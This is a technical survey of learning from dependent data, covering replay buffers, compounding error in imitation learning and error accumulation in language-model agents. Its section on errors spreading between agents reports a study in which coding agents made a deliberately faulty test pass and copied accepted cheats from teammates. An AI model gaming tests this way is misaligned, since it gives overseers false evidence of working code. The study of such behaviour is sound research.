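These are worst-case rates, without constants and logarithms. In the setting of the first row, no algorithm can do better in general than discarding nearly all of the data. With a mixing time of 50, 10,000 steps are therefore about as informative as 200 independent samples. The proof constructs two Markov chains that very probably produce identical data up to step T but have different best-fitting parameters, so no method can reliably get both right. *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes* (2026) uses a similar pair to show that dependence on mixing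 time is unavoidable in a problem from generative modelling.

In the second row, ordinary SGD fails to use all the information in the data. Parallel SGD runs K copies of the model, where K is many times the mixing time τ (for 10,000 steps, the proof needs a factor of more than 60). The first copy trains on steps 1, K + 1, 2K + 1 and so on, the second on steps 2, K + 2, 2K + 2 and so on, and the algorithm averages the results. Each copy trains on nearly independent data, and together they use every step. This reduces only the error due to noise. The error from a poor initial guess still shrinks about τ times more slowly than with independent data, and in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this.

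Much of this theory assumes that the learner does not affect the data. *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise* (2026) explicitly assumes that the next data point depends only on the current one, not on the parameters. This holds for training on a recorded log, but not for an agent that learns while acting, because each update affects which states come next.

### Experience replay

Long-Ji Lin proposed experience replay in 1992. It became standard through the deep Q-network (DQN), the Atari-playing system that Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013 and described more fully in 2015. A DQN learns a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) sets out the procedure:

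1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. It stores (s, a, r, s′) in a buffer of fixed size, where new transitions eventually replace the oldest.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions uniformly at random.
3. For each one, it computes a target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over the possible next actions a′.
4. It adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target, and the agent takes another step.

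The Q in the target comes from a second copy of the network, the target network, whose weights stay fixed between its updates. Without it, every adjustment to the main network would also change the target.

Replay largely removes the correlation within a batch. If a batch is 32 transitions drawn at random from a buffer of a million, it contains 496 pairs, and the two transitions in each pair have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being within 50 steps of each other. Roughly one batch in twenty contains such a pair, whereas in a batch of 32 consecutive steps every pair is that close. Replay also lets the agent learn from the same transition several times, which matters when new data are hard to collect.

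However, shuffling adds no information. If the million transitions came from 1,000 episodes, anything fixed within an episode, such as a robot's mass, has still been sampled only 1,000 times.

The buffer also reflects past policies. If an agent with a full buffer of one million transitions switches from mostly moving left to moving right, 90% of the buffer still dates from before the switch 100,000 steps later. Replay therefore suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) gives this ability as the reason such algorithms can reuse old experience. Even for these algorithms, the batches overrepresent states that the current policy seldom visits.

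Bresler and colleagues gave one of the first proofs that replay helps. On a Gaussian autoregressive chain, their version reduced the slowdown from a factor of τ to about √τ. It divides the stream into buffers, skips the start of each so that the buffers are nearly independent, and samples at random within one buffer before moving to the next. The proof covers only extreme cases. Even at the fastest mixing it allows, it requires buffers of more than 55,000 steps and on the order of 10¹⁹ input variables. But replay also helped in their simulation of a much smaller problem, with ten variables, buffers of 10,000 steps and a mixing time in the tens of thousands. There it began to reduce the error far sooner than ordinary SGD did, in line with the predicted √τ.

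*Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) derives error bounds for deep Q-learning with dependent data. The bounds use an effective sample size instead of the number of transitions.

### Parallel environments

With a simulator, the learner can also decorrelate a batch by running many copies of the environment at once and taking a few recent steps from each. With a fixed policy and separate random starts, the copies are independent. The data also come from the current policy, which avoids stale experience. If all copies start together, though, an early batch contains only early steps, and in a task with phases the learner would see one phase at a time. Staggering the starts avoids this.

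*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) tested whether parallel copies of the environment can replace the replay buffer. Its algorithm, PQN, is a form of Q-learning with no replay buffer and no target network. Besides parallel environments, it relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. On Atari games, PQN was competitive with Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, and ran up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN without needing more data. The paper also proves that layer normalisation can make this kind of learning converge without a buffer, even on data from other policies. Replay may therefore have helped partly by stabilising training, which other methods can also do.

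In *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, an ordinary DQN without a replay buffer earned about half as much reward in later episodes as one with prioritised replay, which samples some transitions more often than others. The comparison has no DQN that samples uniformly from its buffer, so it cannot separate the effect of replay from the effect of the priorities.

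A physical robot cannot be run as a thousand parallel copies, and its onboard memory may be too small for a large replay buffer. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) addresses this case with AVG, an algorithm that updates from each new transition and then discards it. Adding a conventional target network gave AVG no advantage. The paper does not determine whether some other way of consolidating old experience would help, so replay remains the obvious choice when data are scarce and there is enough memory to store them.

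## How a policy's mistakes change its own inputs

A policy can fail in use even if it learned from independent data, because its actions affect what it observes next. A small error leads to a slightly unusual state, where another error is more likely. Researchers call this buildup of errors over an episode "compounding error". They have studied it most closely in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of rewards.

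### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, is ordinary supervised learning. An expert performs the task, and a model learns to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a linear model to predict a human player's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart from screen images of 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the human's laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The learner often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration had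 covered that situation.

In both games, the training states come from the expert's distribution and the test states come from the learner's own. Error on held-out demonstrations measures performance only on the expert's states. More demonstrations of the same kind make that measurement more precise but provide almost no information about the states that only the learner reaches.

### How much a mistake can cost

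In 2010, Ross and Bagnell bounded how much a learner's mistakes can add to its total cost. Suppose that, on the states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert's with average probability ε per step. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. If the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same random outcomes, they follow the same path until the learner's first mistake. The probability of any mistake along the expert's path is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is Tε. After a mistake, the learner may reach states it wasn't trained on, where it could incur the maximum cost of 1 at every step. A mistake therefore adds at most T to the total cost, so the expected extra cost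 is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

The bound is tighter if ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. If the expert takes over one step earlier, the only change is who acts at step t, so the expected cost changes by at most u times the probability of a mistake there. Summing these differences from t = 1 to T shows that a run controlled entirely by the learner costs at most uTε more than one controlled entirely by the expert.

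The size of u depends on the task. It is small if the expert can recover within a few steps. It can be close to T if one wrong jump ends the game, and then the new bound is no better than T²ε. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

Kääriäinen gave an example in 2006 that comes within about a factor of two of the T²ε bound when ε is small. A model predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as input. In training, it always received the correct previous output and had an error rate of ε. The expected number of wrong outputs in use, as Ross and colleagues report it, is

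T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε).

This formula fits a sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol depends on the one before. After one mistake, all later outputs are wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 50 + 0.5 − 45.77, or about 4.7 wrong outputs. If every input were correct, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1. The probability of a slip stays at 0.1%, but the hundredth output has a 9% chance of being wrong. With T = 1,000, the expected number of wrong outputs is about 284, against 1 with correct inputs. The chance that an output is wrong eventually levels off at 50%. A similar problem occurs when a language model's own text becomes its input.

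### DAgger

To reduce the error on the learner's own states, one needs training data from those states. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that collects them:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action that the expert would have taken there.
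4. The algorithm adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, it returns the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take the controls at random during step 2, less often as the rounds go on. In Super Mario Bros., this raised the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, the early rounds filled the dataset with scenes of Mario stuck in one place.

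Because the policy keeps learning, the data are not i.i.d. across rounds, so the proof uses online learning, a theory that allows the data to change from round to round in any way, even adversarially. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the error of policy π on the states that round i's policy, πᵢ, visits. An online learning algorithm has no regret if

average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ (lowest average of ℓᵢ(π) for any single policy π) + γ,

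where γ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.

The left side is the average error of the policies on their own states. At least one of the N policies must do at least as well as the average, so its error on its own states is at most ε_N + γ, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the states visited. The uTε argument then shows that, after roughly uT rounds (ignoring logarithms), this policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant. This bound assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds.

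DAgger needed far fewer rounds in practice. With one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the previously predicted letter was only a small part of the input. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%.

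The guarantee is weak when ε_N is large. If no policy of the chosen type can steer well both on the racing line and at the edge of the track, more rounds will not make ε_N small.

DAgger also requires much more work from the expert, who has to label the states the learner visits with the correct actions in every round. This is easy for a planning program but tedious, and sometimes impossible, for a person. On a physical machine, the half-trained policy has to be in control while it collects the data. A detector for unfamiliar states could limit how often the expert has to step in.

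### Treating the whole trajectory as one example

The quadratic bound was long a main argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning alone can often do better if it minimises the log loss. For one demonstration, this loss is

log(1/π(a₁ | s₁)) + log(1/π(a₂ | s₂)) + … + log(1/π(a_T | s_T)),

where the a's are the expert's actions. Minimising this loss over all demonstrations is maximum-likelihood estimation with whole trajectories, instead of steps, as the i.i.d. examples.

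With n demonstrations and a finite set of |Π| candidate policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's expected reward − learner's expected reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. The horizon does not appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for success, the learner's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

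The proof uses the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever is in control, because they follow the same path until they first disagree. The proof can therefore switch from the expert's states to the learner's without weakening the bound. The older argument uses only the error rate per step, ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, it can only guarantee that at most 10% of episodes contain a mistake, although the true figure could be as low as 0.1% if all the mistakes fall in the same few episodes.

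The result has several conditions:

- The set of candidates must include the expert's policy.
- The total reward must stay within a range that does not grow with T. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| itself grows with T, and the bound is quadratic again for rewards earned at every step.
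- The expert must be deterministic. With a randomising expert, the error generally shrinks only as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

The extra factor of T also depends on the choice of loss, and it can still appear when behaviour cloning only counts wrong actions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that for policies stored as tables, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert.

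Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They scaled the rewards so that the total did not depend on the horizon. As episodes became longer, the gap between learner and expert stayed level on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider.

They also prove that, if rewards come at every step and the policy shares its parameters across steps, no method can improve on the linear rate in general, even if it queries the expert during training and u = 1. The kart experiment does not contradict this, because a linear function of a tiny image almost certainly cannot reproduce a human's steering, so the first condition fails. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not account for such mismatches.

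### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The T²ε bound and the log-loss analysis both require the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do this with Mario's four buttons but not with the Ant's eight torques. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with curves whose slope is never steeper than 1. A learner given n exact points on such a curve can predict the rest to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it never gets a new value exactly right. The error rate ε, which counts every inexact match as an error, is then 1, so the T²ε bound is useless even though every prediction is nearly correct.

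With continuous actions, one has to measure the size of the error instead, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with T. They construct systems that look easy to control, because small disturbances die out exponentially fast both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. Their result covers "simple" policies, which are smooth functions of the current state, possibly with added noise that does not depend on the state. The learner can reach a small error ε_n on the expert's states, but for every algorithm that returns a simple policy, there is at least one of these systems on which the policy's error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε_n, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

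Their one-dimensional illustration shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose the state changes according to

x(t+1) = ±1.1 × x(t) + a(t),

where the sign is the same throughout and the learner does not know it. The expert knows the sign and keeps x at 0, so the demonstrations contain no information about it. A small error then puts the learner at x = 0.001. If it responds with a = kx, the deviation is multiplied at each step by either k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on the sign. At least one of these is 1.1 or more in size, whatever k is. For one of the two signs, the deviation therefore reaches at least 13.8 after 100 steps.

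This small system is unstable when left alone. The main proof adds dimensions to create the same dilemma in stable systems, where doing nothing would be safe but would not imitate the expert. If the system may be unstable when left alone, the growth factor can be as large as 2^T, again up to a ceiling. No algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid this, however complicated its policy.

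When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their stable system, the validation loss of ordinary behaviour cloning fell during training while its error in deployment rose. Random actions did better than all the learned policies.

These worst-case results prove that such systems exist, not that Walker2d is one of them, so they are consistent with the flat curves that Foster and colleagues measured there. If the expert's states spread out enough in every direction, the bound on behaviour cloning's error grows only in proportion to T, rather than exponentially.

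Dividing each torque into bins makes the actions discrete, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) derives conditions under which it does not. With smooth policies and simple binning, the rounding error when the policy runs stays comparable to the error on the expert's data. Some learned discretisations can be accurate on the expert's data but much less accurate when the policy runs.

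### Action chunking

Most recent robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out some or all of it before using a new observation. The usual explanation for why this helps is that it shortens the effective horizon. Over T steps, a policy that chooses ten actions at a time makes only T/10 decisions, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a different explanation, based on stability. A policy that responds to every observation also responds to its own deviations, and the response may enlarge them. It cannot respond while executing a chunk, so in a stable system the deviation shrinks. Suppose each response triples a deviation and each step shrinks it to 80% of its size. Responding at every step multiplies the deviation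 by 3 × 0.8, or 2.4, per step. Responding once every five steps multiplies it by 3 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.98, per chunk, so deviations no longer grow.

If the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the theorem bounds the policy's error in use by a constant times its error on the expert's states, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The robot must carry out the chunk, since predicting ten actions and using only the first does not give this protection.

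Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated precision task for a robot arm. The expert was a trained policy that used only the current state, which the learner could fully observe. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions still raised the success rate drastically. On HalfCheetah, which is unstable when left alone, chunking made performance much worse.

One recommendation for unstable systems is to add noise to the expert's movements in some demonstrations while recording the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the recorded actions include the expert's corrections. On HalfCheetah, this performed about as well as DAgger with a single round of data collection.

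The stability assumption is less certain to hold for robot arms. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. In most states the result was too small or too uncertain to classify, but in the rest the deviation grew more often than it shrank. In the demonstrations for Square, a medium-difficulty task, the median growth rate was 0.017 per step, which would enlarge a deviation by about 50% over the 24 steps measured. Letting the policy respond at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Stability can therefore be only part of why chunking works on these tasks.

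### Delayed policies and the effective horizon

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested the horizon explanation with delayed policies. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so it does not shorten the effective horizon.

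The table gives percentage success rates for policies trained on human demonstrations, with the best chunk length or delay used for each benchmark. Libero-90 is a set of 90 simulated tasks, and the other three rows are single tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

| Benchmark | One action from the latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
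| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 the delayed policy did better than chunking, so making fewer decisions cannot explain chunking's gain. On the Robomimic tasks a fixed delay recovered only part of that gain. Choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of the rest, and in three tasks on a real robot arm it matched or exceeded chunking. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy works partly like an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel, because it learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages. Their explanation is limited, because delayed policies could not match chunking when the robot chose actions 50 to 60 times a second instead of 15 to 20.

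Delays and chunks provably reduce compounding error equally in one class of systems. There, a deviation neither grows nor shrinks by itself, but a policy that observes a deviation of size d may change its action by up to d. Responding at every step can double the deviation each time, so it can grow 2^T-fold over T steps. A chunk of k actions based on one observation adds at most d per step, so the deviation grows at most (k + 1)-fold per chunk, or (k + 1)^(T/k)-fold overall. Over 20 steps, the limit is about a million-fold for single actions and 121-fold for chunks of ten. The bound for a delay of k steps has the same form. Older observations help because the policy's own errors have had less time to affect them.

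These bounds are still exponential for a fixed k, whereas the bound from Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not grow at all, because their systems actively shrink deviations. Neither result conflicts with the 1.05^T lower bound for stable systems, which covers only policies that respond to the current state, and chunked and delayed policies both use older information. The stability argument depends on how much a deviation shrinks before the policy responds to it, not on the number of decisions. A delay also postpones that response, but their theorem covers only chunks.

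Chunking also helps a policy imitate pauses in human demonstrations. In one Libero task, the demonstrators paused for several steps on reaching a drawer handle. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, but a chunked or delayed policy can reproduce the pause.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, think that executing several actions before observing again helps mainly because the experts who gave the demonstrations relied on memory that the policy lacks. They trained policies that saw only the last two observations, using more than 200 demonstrations per task. When the demonstrations came from experts who used only the current state, executing one action at a time worked best. On a furniture-assembly task, reducing compounding error with a variant of DAgger had a much smaller effect. Policies that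 could see enough of the past also did best when they responded at every step.

This seems to conflict with the Tool Hang experiment of Zhang and colleagues, where chunking helped even though the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that the experiment used relatively few demonstrations (100 or 50), so the policy made larger errors, leaving more error to compound. The other is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs could make the remaining actions depend on more than the current state.

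## Dependent errors in language-model agents

The simplest way to predict how a language-model agent will do on a long task is to treat its steps as independent. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes t steps with probability p^t. Like the T²ε bound in imitation learning, this model does not allow for recovery from a mistake. It also assumes that p is the same at every step.

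### The independence model

Setting p^t equal to a chosen success rate s gives the horizon, the number of steps at which the agent's success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. In a 2023 slide deck, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that autoregressive language models, which write one word or word fragment at a time, are "doomed" because their errors accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make similar assumptions but emphasize that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a marginal gain on a test of single steps, makes the horizon ten times longer.

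In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the model to data from the research organisation METR, replacing steps with the minutes a person would need for the task. The hazard is the probability of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If it is constant, every agent has a half-life. For example, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. This one-parameter curve fitted the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. Ord took the fit as tentative evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

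A constant hazard also implies that the horizon for 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the horizon for 50%, making it about three times shorter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that it was four to six times shorter, so the agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts.

Ord changed position in February 2026 with *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which adopts the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k is above 1. Fits to METR's data gave values of k around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, and Ord concluded that an agent's hazard declines during a task.

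### What success curves can and cannot show

The p^t curve often fits well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared it with a threshold and a straight line across 10,664 agent runs, and the p^t curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. But a good p^t fit doesn't show what happens inside a task, and neither does a Weibull fit with k below 1, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks.

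Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 10%. Across all tasks, the failure rate per step falls from 5.5% at the first step to about 1.1% after 50 steps, because almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a curve can occur even when the hazard rises within each task. Within-task values of k = 0.8, 1 and 2 can all produce exactly the same success curve, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks for each value. Running each task twice can distinguish these values. At the length where half of single runs succeed, both runs of a task would succeed 33% of the time for k = 0.8, 36% for k = 1 and 43% for k = 2. A higher k requires larger differences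 between tasks to produce the same curve, so two runs of one task agree more often.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the main analysis, the estimated hazard rose for nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer dataset. But when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length was measured by timing people, this result held for none of them.

The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this on chains of simple calculations with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode on. The first 24 steps were correct in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the chain from 48 to 96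 steps lowered the success rate on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. So agents may do worse on long tasks because the risk of error grows as they work, because long tasks are harder from early on, or both. Telling these explanations apart requires scores for individual steps.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues scored individual turns in a task that requires little reasoning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. The model has all the knowledge and the plan it needs, so it can fail only in execution. Most of the models they tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

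A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Without this rule, one error would make every later turn count as wrong, even if the model made no further errors.

Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline since turn 1 must come from the length of the conversation. Adding errors doesn't change the number of turns, so any further decline comes from the errors.

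Accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so increased size had largely solved the length problem. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake.

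Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than to continue text plausibly. Another is that the software deleted their reasoning after each turn, and they did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect.

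Self-conditioning cannot lower the success rate under the p^t model, because in that model the task fails at the first error. In tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes, which include most practical work, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely.

The 2025 scores are now out of date, but later studies also find that errors cluster. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), GPT-5 solved 90.9% of mathematics problems when its code ran without errors and 61.5% when at least one error occurred. The effect of coding errors is probably smaller than this gap, since hard problems cause both coding errors and wrong answers. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models in dialogues about videos. Models dropped a wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, and 23.5% of the time after giving it for four or more turns in a row. Question difficulty could explain part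 of this decline too. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models took a multiple-choice test, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a wrong answer already in the conversation.

Reasoning does not guarantee a constant hazard either. Both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering, but on at least some problems their risk of error grew faster in the second half of a run than in the first.

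### The ledger experiment

One overall score can hide differences in how errors behave. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) therefore scored the parts of each answer separately in a 400-step ledger task. Each record contains a four-character code, two integers and a random string. The model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, must number the record, repeat the code in capitals, add the integers and copy the string. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead. Its input includes all its earlier answers, right or wrong.

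Over 20 runs, the hazard of a duplicate-recognition error rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it, counting only steps in runs that had not yet made such an error. The rate of errors in the code or the sum stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 per step. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

A plot of the share of runs still free of errors would barely reveal the rise. That share is a product,

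S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_t),

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards at each step, and it falls towards zero whether they rise or stay constant. Suppose code and sum errors occur at 0.0045 per step and recognition errors at 0.0019. If both rates stay constant, about 3 of 20 runs should reach step 300 without an error. If the recognition rate jumps to 0.011 at step 200, about 1 should. With so few runs left, chance could easily produce that difference.

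The rise does not seem to come mainly from self-conditioning. Serval also counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, so that the history contained no errors, and the hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These are very few errors, but other details suggest that the task itself becomes harder as the list of codes to remember grows. Late in the run, the model was no worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, but it missed repeats from further back, which could occur only late, and it increasingly mistook new codes for old ones (39 times after step 200, compared with once before).

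The counter failed differently. In a follow-up, Serval waited until at least step 100 and then raised the counter in the model's latest answer by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. Each new line correctly added 1 to the line before, so under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule the model would have made no further mistakes. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

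Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record, which made the model lose count within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. After a single reminder of the correct count, the model counted correctly for at least five steps in 8 of 15 such runs, but later went wrong again in 4 of those 8. With a reminder at every step, it never lost count. The reminders came from the test program, which always had the correct count. A deployed agent would need its own reliable source for the count.

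### Errors that spread between agents

Agents that read each other's work can pass on their errors, so running several agents on one problem does not guarantee independence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code to fit the test and to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

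In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The cheats were not randomly assigned to teams, so differences between the problems may account for part of this gap. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled which submissions the agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Luna's 44% baseline was high because the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone prompted many agents to cheat.

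The independence model is therefore badly wrong for teams. If four agents each cheat independently with probability 7%, all four will cheat in about one team in 40,000. But suppose that they do this in the first round, and that in any team where a cheat is accepted, each agent cheats with probability 94% in the second round. Then all four will cheat in the second round in about one team in five.

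Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters among the others grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

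Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did when it was shown as accepted.

### Which errors can be corrected

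In these experiments, only the ledger's mistakes in codes and sums look roughly independent, and the data cannot rule out that their rate doubled late in the run. Wrong totals lead to more wrong totals in models that don't reason, and accepted cheats lead to more cheating in a team. The corrupted counter is an intermediate case because one error persists without causing new ones.

Changing an agent's context can correct an error that exists only in its text. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by giving a model only its most recent turns, which works when the task requires only the latest total. Prompting models to check their own totals helped much less, because the checks took up context and contained mistakes. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when models received the full conversation, but not when they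 received a verified summary of the current state. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task.

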